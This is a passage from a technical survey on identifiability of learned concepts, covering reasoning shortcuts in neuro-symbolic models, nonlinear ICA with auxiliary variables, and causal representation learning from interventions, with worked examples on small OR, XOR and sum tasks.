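The following table repeats the count for the three small tasks when the rules are learned. The first column of numbers gives the number of concept maps for which at least one rule predicts every label correctly. In the OR task, for example, (0, 0) can map to any of the four vectors as long as none of the other three maps to the same vector, which allows 4 × 3³ = 108 maps.

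| Task | Maps that fit some rule | Invertible | Intended semantics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 108 | 24 | 8 |
| XOR | 84 | 24 | 8 |
| Sum | 48 | 24 | 8 |

With fixed rules, the corresponding numbers of invertible maps were 6, 4 and 2. Once the rule can adapt, the labels no longer rule out any invertible map for any task and only limit collapse. Every task then leaves 16 invertible maps that mix the concepts.

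Bortolotti and colleagues count pairs of a map and a rule, and treat two rules as different even if they disagree only on concept vectors that the extractor never outputs. This doubles the first column to 216, 168 and 96. They would subtract the eight pairs with the intended semantics from each total, leaving 208, 160 and 88 joint shortcuts.

The same convention explains much of the contrast they report for the parity task. With only a few possible digits, they found 64 ordinary shortcuts but about 100,000 joint ones. When they counted rules that differ only on unused vectors as one, about 127 joint shortcuts remained. Learning the rule still makes the problem harder, but most of the 100,000 differ only in ways that don't affect the training data.

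### The identifiability theorem

The counts so far include only deterministic maps, but a probabilistic extractor allows infinitely many others. Bortolotti and colleagues proved a theorem that makes it possible to ignore these under three assumptions:

1. The input determines the concepts.
2. The true rule is deterministic, so each concept vector has exactly one label. This can fail if the vocabulary is too small. A driving model with the concept "pedestrian" but no concept for traffic lights would find that the same concept vector sometimes means "stop" and sometimes "go".
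3. The inference layer satisfies extremality, a condition on how it treats uncertain concepts.

By the theorem, if no deterministic joint shortcuts exist, every model that satisfies these assumptions and fits the label distribution as well as possible has the intended semantics. Marconato and colleagues give a version for fixed rules, in which the extractor predicts the true concepts for all inputs that can occur if no deterministic shortcuts exist.

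The proof uses the fact that any probabilistic concept map is a weighted average of deterministic ones. Suppose a model mixes a correct map with another one. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, the other map should give the wrong label for some true concept vector. The extractor can mix the maps on images with this vector in two ways. It can follow the wrong map with certainty on some of the images, and the model then gets their labels wrong. Or it can spread its probability on a single image over two concept vectors with different labels, which also reduces the fit because of extremality.

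### Extremality

Write ω(p) for the label probabilities that the inference layer produces from a distribution p over concept vectors. Let c and c′ be two vectors whose most likely labels differ. The layer satisfies extremality if, for every weight λ strictly between 0 and 1,

max<sub>y</sub> ω(λc + (1 − λ)c′)<sub>y</sub> < max( max<sub>y</sub> ω(c)<sub>y</sub>, max<sub>y</sub> ω(c′)<sub>y</sub> )

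where λc + (1 − λ)c′ is the distribution that gives c the probability λ and c′ the rest. In other words, a layer that hesitates between two concept vectors with different labels must be less confident than it could be if it were certain of one of them.

If the driving rule is fixed and gives each of the four concept vectors its own label, there are no deterministic shortcuts. If the extractor gives the true vector a probability of 0.6 and some other vector 0.4 for every image, a probabilistic inference layer gives the correct label a probability of only 0.6. Maximum-likelihood training would push this probability towards 1, which it can reach only if the extractor gives the true vector a probability of 1.

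If the layer instead picks the most probable concept vector and applies the rule to it alone, the correct label gets a probability of 1, so the training loss doesn't discourage the extractor from leaving a probability of 0.4 on the wrong vector. This layer violates extremality, and the model has a probabilistic shortcut even though the task has no deterministic ones.

Extremality does not rule out mixtures of two vectors with the same label, such as (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the OR task. The theorem excludes these mixtures only by requiring that there be no deterministic shortcuts to mix.

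Bortolotti and colleagues show that several common designs satisfy the condition, including DeepProbLog, the Semantic Loss and Deep Symbolic Learning. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its rule as a table. It picks the most probable concept vector, but they treat this step as part of the extractor, so the inference layer never receives an uncertain input.

Concept bottleneck models, which Bortolotti and colleagues analyse with a linear layer followed by a softmax, do not satisfy extremality for arbitrary weights. A softmax never gives any label a probability of exactly 1, so these models can approach the best possible fit but not reach it. Bortolotti and colleagues prove extremality for models in which, for each concept vector, one label has a clearly larger weight than the others. If the largest weight exceeds every other by at least log M and the others lie within log M of each other, that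 label has a probability of at least 1 / (1 + (|Y| − 1) / M), where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels and M = 99, this is 0.99.

### When no deterministic shortcuts remain

The theorem's main condition is hard to meet. With learned rules and an unrestricted extractor, two binary concepts leave 16 invertible maps that mix them, whatever the task labels are. The number of such maps grows with the number of concepts. With three binary concepts, only 3! × 2³ = 48 of the 8! = 40,320 invertible maps have the intended semantics. Bortolotti and colleagues show that even many additional tasks, or perfect reconstruction of the input, would remove only the maps that collapse different concept values into one. Removing the mixing maps as well requires either concept labels or a restriction on the extractor.

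One such restriction is to read each digit separately with the same network, as they did in all their experiments. A deterministic reader of binary digits can then be correct, reverse every digit, always answer 0, or always answer 1. The two constant readers fail in all three tasks because they give every digit the same value. If the model learns the rules, the correct and reversed readers both have the intended semantics, so no deterministic joint shortcuts remain for OR, XOR or the sum.

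The proof assumes that at most one concept map fits a given rule, but both the correct map and the reversed map fit XOR. If an extractor could give each map a probability of one half, it would assign an image of two 0s equally to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The label would be certain, but the concepts would be useless. Reading each digit separately prevents this. If a reader had some chance of reading a 0 as a 1, it would produce all four vectors for an image of two 0s, and the learned rule would have to give them all the same label.

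When the rules are fixed, OR and the sum rule out the reversal, so the same reader identifies the concepts exactly. XOR still allows the reversal, which Marconato and colleagues count as a shortcut. The reversed reader is therefore acceptable if the model learns the XOR rule from data, but not if an expert supplies it. The model's concepts and predictions are the same in both cases, but in the second the expert has specified in advance what a 1 should mean.

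## How auxiliary variables and interventions make latent factors recoverable

The impossibility proofs for ICA assume that all observations come from one fixed distribution. In practice, data often come from several sources, such as recordings made at different hours of the day. If the distribution of the latent factors differs between sources while the mixing function stays the same, a learner can often recover the factors up to order and scale. Researchers call each dataset with its own latent distribution an environment. In the recording example, the hour is the auxiliary variable.

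### Two Gaussian factors in two environments

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the mixing be linear. Their scatter plot is a round cloud, so a learner cannot distinguish them from the rotated components

ẑ₁ = z₁ cos θ − z₂ sin θ

ẑ₂ = z₁ sin θ + z₂ cos θ

for any angle θ. Now add a second environment with the same mixing function, in which the variances are 1 and 4. The cloud becomes an ellipse, and the covariance of the rotated components is

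(1 − 4) sin θ cos θ = −(3/2) sin 2θ

At 45 degrees, for example, both components have a variance of 2.5 and their correlation is −0.6. A learner who requires independent components in both environments can therefore reject this rotation. The covariance is zero only if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, so the learner can still swap the factors or change their signs but can no longer mix them.

The learner needs to be given only which environment each sample belongs to, not the new variances. But the second environment must change the two factors' variances by different amounts. If both variances rose to 4, the cloud would stay round and every rotation would remain possible.

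### Comparing densities under nonlinear mixing

Covariances are not enough when the mixing is nonlinear, but the learner can compare the densities of the observations. The density at an observation x depends on the density of the factors behind it and on how much the mixing function stretches the space around it. The stretching is the same in every environment, so it cancels when the learner subtracts one log-density from another. With p₁ and p₂ for the densities in the two environments above,

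log p₂(x) − log p₁(x) = (3/8) z₂² − log 2

The left-hand side depends only on the observations. With enough data, the learner can therefore compute z₂² for every observation, up to scale and an added constant, without knowing the mixing function. With a third environment with variances 4 and 1, the learner could compute z₁² in the same way.

Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, turned this idea into a training method for time series:

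1. Cut the series into segments, and treat each segment as an environment.
2. Train a neural network to predict which segment an observation comes from. Its final layer must be linear.
3. With unlimited data, the best such classifier computes the differences between the segments' log-densities, because these determine how probable each segment is.
4. The features in the last hidden layer are then weighted sums of one function per factor. If the factors are Gaussian and only their variances change, this function is the square.
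5. Apply linear ICA to the features to separate the sums. This works because the squares, unlike the factors themselves, are not Gaussian.

Squaring loses the sign of each factor, but Hyvärinen and Morioka show that the learner can in principle restore it. The observations with zᵢ = 0 divide the data space into two halves, and the learner can treat the factor as positive in one and negative in the other.

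An earlier proof for general nonlinear mixing required every factor to have a different autocorrelation, meaning a different pattern of dependence on its own past. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, call this requirement rather unrealistic in many cases.

### The general theorem and its three requirements

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner replaced the time segment with an arbitrary auxiliary variable u. It could be the previous observation in a time series, a class label, or the sound that accompanies an image. Their network learns to tell real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the theory to variational autoencoders, which learn to encode data as latent variables and to regenerate the data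 from them. In their identifiable version, the latent distribution depends on u:

p(z | u) = Π<sub>i</sub> [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] · exp( Σ<sub>j</sub> T<sub>ij</sub>(zᵢ) λ<sub>ij</sub>(u) )

The index i runs over the n factors, and j runs from 1 to k. The functions Qᵢ and T<sub>ij</sub> are the same for all values of u, the weights λ<sub>ij</sub> vary with u, and Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A Gaussian factor with mean 0 and a changing variance σ² has k = 1, with T(z) = z² and λ = −1/(2σ²). If its mean also changes, k is 2.

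Apart from technical conditions on noise and smoothness, the theorem has three requirements:

- **Conditional independence.** For each fixed value of u, the factors are independent of one another.
- **Injective mixing.** Different factor values never produce the same observation, apart from noise.
- **Sufficient variability.** There are nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u<sub>nk</sub>, such that the nk × nk matrix L with columns λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u<sub>nk</sub>) − λ(u₀) is invertible.

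To see what each requirement contributes, suppose that a second model with factors ẑ fits the same data, and leave out the noise. Injectivity guarantees that every observation corresponds to exactly one z and one ẑ, so the two models' factors can be compared observation by observation. Conditional independence turns the log-density of the factors into a sum in which each term involves a single factor. Subtracting the log-density for u₀ from those for the other values of u removes the stretching and the functions Qᵢ. This leaves nk equations, which in matrix form are

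LᵀT(z) = L̂ᵀT̂(ẑ) + b

where hats mark the quantities of the second model and b is a constant vector. Since L is invertible, the equations have the solution

T(z) = A T̂(ẑ) + c

for some matrix A and constant vector c. The two models agree on the functions T<sub>ij</sub> of the factors up to a linear map.

For the environments with variances (1, 1), (1, 4) and (4, 1), the columns of L are (0, 3/8) and (3/8, 0), so L is invertible. If the third environment had variances 1 and 9 instead, both columns would start with 0, and L would not be invertible because the first factor's variance never changes. The requirement is sufficient but not always necessary, since the theorem requires three environments for two factors with k = 1, but two were enough in the linear example.

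### From a linear map to separate factors

The matrix A may still mix the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that it only reorders them, apart from changes of scale, if the mixing is smooth enough and either k is at least 2 or each T is non-monotonic, as the square is. The Gaussian example shows why the square helps. Suppose a learned component satisfies

ẑ₁² = a z₁² + b z₂² + c

Differentiating with respect to z₁ and z₂ gives

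ẑ₁ · ∂ẑ₁/∂z₁ = a z₁ and ẑ₁ · ∂ẑ₁/∂z₂ = b z₂

Wherever ẑ₁ is 0, both right-hand sides must be 0. If neither a nor b were 0, this could happen only at the point z₁ = z₂ = 0. But ẑ₁ is one coordinate of a smooth invertible map of the plane, so it is 0 along a curve. Therefore a or b must be 0, and ẑ₁ depends on only one factor.

The argument fails when only the means of Gaussian factors change. Suppose both variances are always 1 and the means in three environments are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The data then form three round clouds with different centres. A rotation moves the centres, but the clouds stay round and their components stay independent. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that A cannot be reduced to a reordering in such cases, however many environments there are.

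Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner also have a theorem that doesn't assume the exponential form above and recovers each factor directly. It needs 2n + 1 values of u, so eleven values for five factors. Its proof uses the fact that the learned components, too, are independent given u. The difference between their log-densities for two values of u is then a sum of terms with one component each, and its mixed derivative with respect to ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ is 0. In terms of the true factors, this means

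Σ<sub>i</sub> [ Δqᵢ″ · (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) + Δqᵢ′ · ∂²zᵢ/∂ẑ₁∂ẑ₂ ] = 0

where Δqᵢ′ and Δqᵢ″ are the changes in the first and second derivatives of factor i's log-density. There are 2n unknowns in this equation, two for each factor. The remaining 2n values of u, each compared with u₀, supply 2n equations. If these are linearly independent, all the unknowns are 0. In particular, (∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₁)(∂zᵢ/∂ẑ₂) = 0, so no factor depends on both learned components.

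This theorem excludes the case k = 1, which Hyvärinen and colleagues describe as too simple to provide the necessary variability. They also warn against choosing u as a deterministic function of the observation, because the factors may then no longer be independent given u. This matters when u is a label that a rule computes from concepts.

Both theorems concern continuous factors. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that their result also covered discrete observations, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Based on experiments, they still think identifiability is probably achievable for discrete observations.

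### Factors that influence one another

Conditional independence is often unrealistic. For example, if the auxiliary variable is the city where a traffic scene was filmed, pedestrian behavior still depends on the traffic lights within each city. Causal representation learning allows such dependence between factors, but it needs environments that arise from interventions.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, distinguish three kinds of intervention. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its direct causes, and is also called imperfect if some dependence remains. For example, a campaign might persuade some pedestrians to stop crossing on red. A perfect intervention removes the dependence but lets the variable vary at random, as when actors on a test track cross at times drawn by lot. A do-intervention fixes the variable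 at one value.

Without interventions, a learner could always replace the causal variables with independent ones. Each variable in a causal model is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent. A second model can therefore treat the noise terms as the latent factors and include the causal mechanisms in its mixing function. This second model produces the same observations but contains no causal relations.

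Squires and colleagues illustrate the problem with two latent variables. In their example, Z₂ causes Z₁, with

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁

and the observations are

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Substituting the first equation into the others gives

X₁ = −2ε₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2ε₁ − 3Z₂

so a model with the independent latent variables ε₁ and Z₂ fits equally well. An intervention that lowers the variance of Z₂ from 1 to 1/4 doesn't help. In both models, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8 and that of X₂ from 13 to 6.25.

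A perfect intervention on Z₁ does distinguish them. The false model's first variable is ε₁, which it computes from the observations as Z₁ + Z₂. Before the intervention, this sum is independent of Z₂. Afterwards, Z₁ no longer compensates for changes in Z₂, so the sum is correlated with Z₂. This rules out the false model, because a perfect intervention cannot make two independent variables dependent.

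### How many interventions a linear model needs

When both the mixing and the causal relations are linear, Squires and colleagues prove that d latent variables are identifiable from observational data (data without interventions) and one perfect intervention on each variable. The learner does not need to know which variable each intervention targets. Once a convention fixes the scales, the variables are determined except for their order, which can vary only as far as the causal graph allows.

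In the worst case, d interventions are also necessary. If the causal variables were observed, d − 1 would be enough, so recovering them from a mixture requires one more. With two latent variables and an intervention only on the effect, the learner can still find the direction of causation, but preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the model's parameters remain undetermined.

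The proof is an algorithm that compares the inverse covariance matrices of the observations with and without an intervention. The difference between the two matrices has rank 1 if the variable intervened on has no causes among the latent variables, and rank 2 otherwise. The algorithm starts with the variables that have no causes, removes their contribution, and continues down the graph. With soft interventions, it can determine which variables influence which others, but cannot distinguish direct from indirect influence. For example, if A causes B and B causes C, the algorithm cannot determine whether A also affects C directly.

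*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extended the result to models with more latent than observed variables. One perfect intervention per latent variable is still sufficient, and in the worst case necessary.

### Interventions without linearity

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, dropped the assumption of linearity for both the mixing function and the causal mechanisms. For two variables, they need observational data and one perfect intervention on each variable. Suppose V₁ causes V₂. Dividing the density of the observations under an intervention on V₁ by their observational density cancels the mixing function and the mechanism of V₂. If the learned model has Z₁ in the place of V₁, this leaves

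q̃₁(z₁) / q₁(z₁) = p̃₁(v₁) / p₁(v₁)

where p and q are the densities in the true and learned models, and the tilde marks the intervention. The left-hand side does not depend on z₂, so v₁ cannot depend on it either, provided that the ratio on the right is strictly increasing or decreasing. A perfect intervention on V₂ then makes V₂ independent of V₁, which allows the proof to show that V₂ depends only on Z₂.

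The derivation assumes that the learned model assigns each intervention to the right variable. If the model swaps the two targets, the ratio for V₁ has to equal one that involves both variables, and the derivation fails. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule this out with a genericity condition, which requires an intervention on V₁ to change the distribution of the ratio p̃₂(v₂) / p₂(v₂ | v₁). They argue that this should hold unless the mechanisms and interventions are finely tuned to one another.

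For any number of variables n, they require two different perfect interventions on each variable, which makes 2n datasets. The learner must know which two datasets share a target, but need not know what the target is. Experimenters could get such pairs by repeating an experiment with a different setting of the same device. The learner does not need observational data, because it can compare the two datasets in each pair directly.

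They assume perfect interventions because imperfect ones may change only a variable's noise. A model that treats the noise terms as the latent factors would then also fit every dataset. They also assume faithfulness, meaning that the variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, not because two influences happen to cancel out.

von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that no interventional data could determine the order and scale of the variables completely. For any permitted reordering or change of scale, and any intervention on the original variables, there is an intervention on equally many new variables that produces the same observations. This makes interventions unsuitable, by themselves, for giving concepts their intended names.

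*Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) addresses recovery of the graph alone. It gives conditions under which at most one unknown intervention per hidden variable is enough, even if the number of hidden variables is unknown and faithfulness fails.

### Pairs from before and after an intervention

The datasets in all these results contain different samples. A learner needs less variety if it sees the same scene immediately before and after an intervention, as in two frames of a video in which somebody presses a switch. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) studies such pairs, in which only the noise of the targeted variable changes. The targets are unknown, but perfect interventions on each individual variable must occur with non-zero probability, as must pairs with no intervention.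 Real-valued causal variables and their graph are then identifiable up to relabelling and changes of scale.

The proof has three steps:

1. The pairs fall into groups according to the target. With n variables, all pairs with a given target lie on a surface of dimension n + 1, since n numbers describe the scene before the intervention and one more describes the target's new value. Different targets give different surfaces, so two models that fit the data must sort the pairs into the same groups.
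2. After a perfect intervention, the target's new value is independent of the earlier scene. The corresponding learned variable must have the same property. For real-valued variables, this implies that it depends on the target alone.
3. The causal mechanisms and the graph then match too.

The theorem does not cover two binary concepts, but the effect of such pairs can be checked by hand. Assume that neither concept influences the other, and that each pair of images differs in exactly one concept. If the model must also explain each pair by a change in one predicted concept, an invertible concept map must send combinations that differ in one concept to combinations that also differ in one. Of the 24 invertible maps, only the eight that at most exchange or reverse concepts do this, so the pairs would remove all 16 maps that mix the concepts. Under the fixed OR rule, the pairs would reduce the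 invertible valid maps from six to two, the identity and the exchange.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning (2022)* points out that such pairs carry much more information than separate datasets. They are harder to obtain, and Squires and colleagues say unpaired data are more realistic in fields such as biology.

The table summarises what each identifiability result for causal variables requires.

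| Setting | Data required |
|---|---|
| Linear mixing and mechanisms, d variables | Observational data and one perfect intervention per variable |
| Nonparametric, two variables | Observational data, one perfect intervention per variable, and genericity |
| Nonparametric, n variables | Two different perfect interventions per variable, with known pairing |
| Nonparametric, paired observations | One collection of pairs that includes perfect interventions on every variable and pairs without an intervention |

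### Invariance as a common explanation

Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, explain many such results by what stays the same between datasets. In the two-environment example, z₁ has variance 1 in both environments. The rotated component ẑ₁ also has variance 1 in the first, but in the second its variance is

cos²θ + 4 sin²θ = 1 + 3 sin²θ

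It keeps its distribution only if sin θ = 0. A learner that looks for a linear component with variance 1 and an unchanged distribution will therefore find z₁, up to sign.

Their main theorem generalises this. Suppose some property of a group of factors is the same in at least two datasets, and the learner knows which datasets these are. An encoder recovers the group as a block if this property of its selected outputs is also the same across these datasets, and if those outputs retain all the information in the group. Without the second condition, the encoder could satisfy the first by outputting a constant. If the learner knows enough invariances to isolate each factor in its own block, it recovers all the factors separately.

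| Data | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Two views of one scene | The values of the shared factors |
| Datasets with and without an intervention on one variable | The distribution of the variables that the target does not influence |
| Time series with actions | The distribution of the unaffected factors, given the previous time step |
| Several prediction tasks on the same inputs | The factors on which the tasks jointly depend |

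The theorem also requires the property to change for any smooth function that depends on a factor outside the group. Otherwise the encoder could include such a factor without violating the constraints. Yao and colleagues compare this condition to the variability assumptions in earlier work. Factors outside every group, such as z₂ in the example, are generally not recoverable, although they can be if they are independent of the recovered ones and the encoder preserves all the information in the data.

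Yao and colleagues present 30 earlier identifiability results as special cases. They also derive a new result, that a single imperfect intervention per variable is enough to recover the variables under nonparametric mixing. The noise-only interventions that von Kügelgen and colleagues describe don't contradict this result, though they seem to, because they violate the condition on outside factors. When only the noise of a cause changes, the noise of its effect keeps its distribution, even though a learner needs the value of the cause to compute that noise.

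The account does not directly cover proofs that follow Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, which rely on how the densities change with the auxiliary variable. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning (2026)* proposes a broader formulation that unifies causal and traditional representation learning.

To test whether the invariances must come from real interventions, Yao and colleagues simulated three variables in a chain, where z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃. They then replaced z₂ with new random values but still computed z₃ from the old ones. No intervention on z₂ could have this effect, because z₃ would respond to the new values. The distributions of z₁ and z₃ stayed the same, and a method designed for interventions recovered both variables. The learned block explained 86 per cent of the variance in z₁ and 87 per cent in z₃, but only 7 per cent in z₂. Recovering the variables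 therefore did not require interpreting the change causally, though Yao and colleagues argue that learning the causal graph often does require explicit causal assumptions.

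## Whether a knowledge base acts as an auxiliary variable

In a neuro-symbolic task, the label seems a natural auxiliary variable, since every training image has one and the knowledge base connects it to the concepts. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner named class labels as a possible auxiliary variable. If labels did play this role, theorems from nonlinear ICA would show when labels and rules identify the concepts.

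Marconato and colleagues suggested in 2023 that knowledge-guided learning could be a new way to obtain identifiable representations, but they did not work out how labels compare with auxiliary variables. The counts and calculations for the small tasks below therefore come from the two fields' definitions, not from a published theorem.

### What the label and the auxiliary variable share

Labels and auxiliary variables both shrink the set of solutions by giving the learner information it could not get from the inputs alone. A suitable second environment ruled out almost every rotation of the two Gaussian factors, and the labels and rules ruled out most of the 256 concept maps in each small task.

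The ICA theorem requires injective mixing, conditional independence and sufficient variability. The first requirement carries over directly, since the theory of reasoning shortcuts also assumes that the input determines the concepts. The label meets neither of the other two in any of the three small tasks.

### Concepts that depend on each other once the label is fixed

Under XOR, images labelled 0 show two 0s or two 1s, and images labelled 1 show a 0 and a 1 in either order, so within each label one digit determines the other. The table gives the distribution of the concepts for each label if the four combinations are equally common.

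| Task | Label | P(g₁ = 1) | P(g₂ = 1) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | none, both constant |
| OR | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/2 |
| XOR | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | none, both constant |
| Sum | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | none, both constant |

The concepts are dependent once the label is fixed because the label is their common effect. If the car has to stop and there is no red light, there must be a pedestrian, even if pedestrians and red lights are unrelated overall. *Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) describes the standard ICA model as a process that generates the factors from the auxiliary variable and random noise, with the factors independent once the auxiliary variable is fixed. In a neuro-symbolic task, the label is instead an output, and the concepts are the input.

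An ICA method that treated the XOR label as an auxiliary variable would be misled, because it would look for two components that are independent within each label. The true concepts fail this test, but the pair (g₁ XOR g₂, g₁) passes because its first component equals the label and so is constant within each label. Of the 24 invertible concept maps, the 16 that mix the concepts pass, and the eight that only exchange or reverse concepts fail. Each label allows two concept vectors, which are opposite corners of a square. The predicted concepts are independent within a label only if the map moves these two vectors to adjacent corners, and the eight failing maps keep them opposite.

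DeepProbLog makes a different independence assumption. Its extractor treats the concepts as independent given the image. If the image determines the concepts, an extractor that assigns probability 1 to one value of each concept satisfies this assumption, however strongly the concepts depend on each other given the label.

Some rules do preserve independence. If the concepts are independent overall and every combination occurs, they stay independent given the label exactly when each label allows a set of values for each concept and every combination of those values. A car might brake hard for a pedestrian, brake gently if there is only a red light, and otherwise drive on. This rule meets the condition because "brake hard" means there is a pedestrian and the light may or may not be red, while the other two labels determine both concepts.

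Independence of the concepts given the label does not in itself help the predictor, because training never tests for it. Suppose the label equals g₁. The concepts are then independent given the label, but 16 maps are still valid, as many as under XOR. Four of them are invertible, and two of these mix the concepts, for example by replacing g₂ with g₁ XOR g₂. Under XOR, the concepts are not independent given the label, yet all four invertible maps keep them separate.

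### Little variation between labels

The ICA proofs obtain information about each factor by comparing the density of an observation under different values of the auxiliary variable. For a label y, Bayes' rule gives

p(x | y) / p(x) = p(y | x) / p(y)

If the image determines the label, the right-hand side is 1/p(y) for every image with that label and 0 for every other image. The comparison therefore recovers only the label. For example, when two digits from 0 to 9 are added, ten pairs sum to 9, and the ratio is the same for all ten.

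The sufficient variability requirement concerns how each factor's distribution changes with the auxiliary variable. A binary concept has one adjustable weight, λ = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a 1. Two binary concepts would therefore need three label values, and their weights would have to change in different ways. Under XOR, both weights are 0 for both labels, so they do not change. In the OR task, both weights change in the same way between the two labels. The sum task has three labels, but the weights still change together. Labels that determine a concept's value also make its λ infinite, which the form of the theorem does not allow.

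More labels do not remove the problem. A digit from 0 to 9 has nine adjustable weights, so the theorem would require 2 × 9 + 1 = 19 values for two digits, which is exactly the number of possible sums. But if both digits have the same distribution, conditioning on a sum changes both distributions in the same way, so the matrix in the theorem cannot be invertible.

The ICA theorem gives sufficient conditions for identifiability and concerns continuous factors, so these failures mean only that it offers no guarantee here. The valid maps prove that the concepts are not identifiable.

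Labels that depend on the concepts with some randomness would carry more graded information. Suppose human drivers stop in 99 per cent of scenes with both a pedestrian and a red light, 95 per cent with only a pedestrian, 90 per cent with only a red light and 2 per cent with neither, and suppose the knowledge base contains these rates. No deterministic shortcut remains, because every combination has its own rate. But for a scene with only a pedestrian, an extractor could give a probability of 5/9 to both reasons and 4/9 to a red light alone. The predicted rate would be

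5/9 × 0.99 + 4/9 × 0.90 = 0.95

which is correct. Marconato and colleagues had noted in 2023 that uncertain solutions of this kind can exist when the rule isn't deterministic, even if they are not mixtures of deterministic ones.

### A relation that the learner knows in advance

In one respect, the knowledge base provides more than an auxiliary variable. The identifiable variational autoencoder of Khemakhem and colleagues has to learn how the auxiliary variable changes the factors. A second model that swaps two factors along with their weights λ produces the same data. A neuro-symbolic predictor receives the function β from concepts to labels before training, so it cannot adjust β to compensate for a swap.

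This can fix the names of the concepts if the rule treats them differently. The rule with two kinds of braking has four valid maps. Two are invertible, and of these, only the identity keeps the concepts separate. If the model had to learn this rule, all eight maps that exchange or reverse concepts would fit the labels. When the rule is given, only one of the eight fits, whereas each of the three small tasks leaves at least two. The braking rule therefore determines both names once something else prevents the concepts from merging or mixing.

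The other invertible map under the braking rule exchanges (1, 0) and (1, 1). With this map, a model reports pedestrians correctly but reports a red light whenever there is exactly one reason to brake. The ICA methods are designed to exclude such mixtures, so they can separate concepts that the rule allows a model to mix. The known rule can in turn determine names that ICA leaves undetermined.

Prior knowledge would have a similar effect in ICA. In the example with two environments, the environments let the learner separate the factors, but naming a factor requires knowing something about it. Only one factor's variance changes between the environments. A learner who knew that this factor was traffic noise could tell which recovered factor to label as traffic noise. Its sign would remain unknown, because a Gaussian with mean 0 has the same distribution when its sign is flipped.

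### A known mechanism

*Properties from Mechanisms* studies a problem in which the learner does have such knowledge. In the main example, a camera films bouncing balls. The hidden state z contains their positions and velocities, an unknown function f turns the state into an image, and a known mechanism m, the laws of motion, turns each state into the next:

xₜ = f(zₜ) and zₜ₊₁ = m(zₜ)

A second model with the states ẑ = T(z) fits the same film if its states also follow the laws of motion. The true next state is m(z), which the second model represents as T(m(z)). The known mechanism requires the same state to be m(T(z)). The two must agree for every z, so

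T ∘ m = m ∘ T

Ahuja and colleagues prove that these are the only solutions. The learner recovers the state up to equivariances of the mechanism, which are invertible transformations that give the same result whether applied before or after it. A change of units is often one of them. If the laws of motion hold in metres, they may also hold in inches, and then the film does not determine which unit the model uses.

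The following table compares this argument with the one for concept maps.

| | Known mechanism | Known rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | consecutive observations xₜ and xₜ₊₁ | an input x and its label y |
| True relation | zₜ₊₁ = m(zₜ) | y = β(g) |
| Learned variables | ẑ = T(z) | c = α(g) |
| Condition on the learned variables | ẑₜ₊₁ = m(ẑₜ) | y = β(c) |
| Remaining solutions | T ∘ m = m ∘ T | β ∘ α = β |
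| Transformations considered | invertible only | all |

T appears on both sides because the mechanism's output is also hidden, so the model can transform it along with the input. A label is observed, so the model can't transform it. If a model doubled both digits in an addition task, it would turn 4 + 5 into 8 + 10, and the sum would no longer match the label 9. The rule must therefore be invariant under α, meaning that applying α to the concepts leaves the label unchanged.

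Rules without visible labels can match the mechanism theorem exactly. For example, a British traffic light repeats four phases in order: red, red with amber, green, and amber. Suppose a model receives consecutive images of the light and has to name the phases using only their order. Of the 24 one-to-one ways to assign the names, only four respect the order, namely the correct one and those that shift every name by one, two or three phases. Labelling the green images "go" would leave only the correct assignment.

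An example by Takemura and colleagues has the same structure. Three outputs must each be one more than the last, with 0 following 2, and the three solutions are the equivariances of adding one modulo 3. Takemura and colleagues describe these solutions as rotational symmetries of the constraints and do not connect them to mechanisms. Ahuja and colleagues state their theorem for vectors of real numbers, but the proof only composes invertible functions, so it also works for finite sets of concepts.

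### What the mechanism theorem assumes about collapse

Ahuja and colleagues consider only encoders that are invertible on the data. They describe this as assuming that the problem of reconstructing the observations is already solved, and acknowledge that the assumption is strong. It rules out maps that collapse concepts, which are most of the valid maps in the OR and XOR tasks.

A mechanism sometimes rules out collapse by itself. In the traffic light example, a model cannot give every phase the same name, because the name must change from one image to the next. The name of one phase also determines the names of all the others. But if the mechanism swaps two concepts at each step, a model that always predicts (0, 0) satisfies the rule, since swapping two zeros changes nothing.

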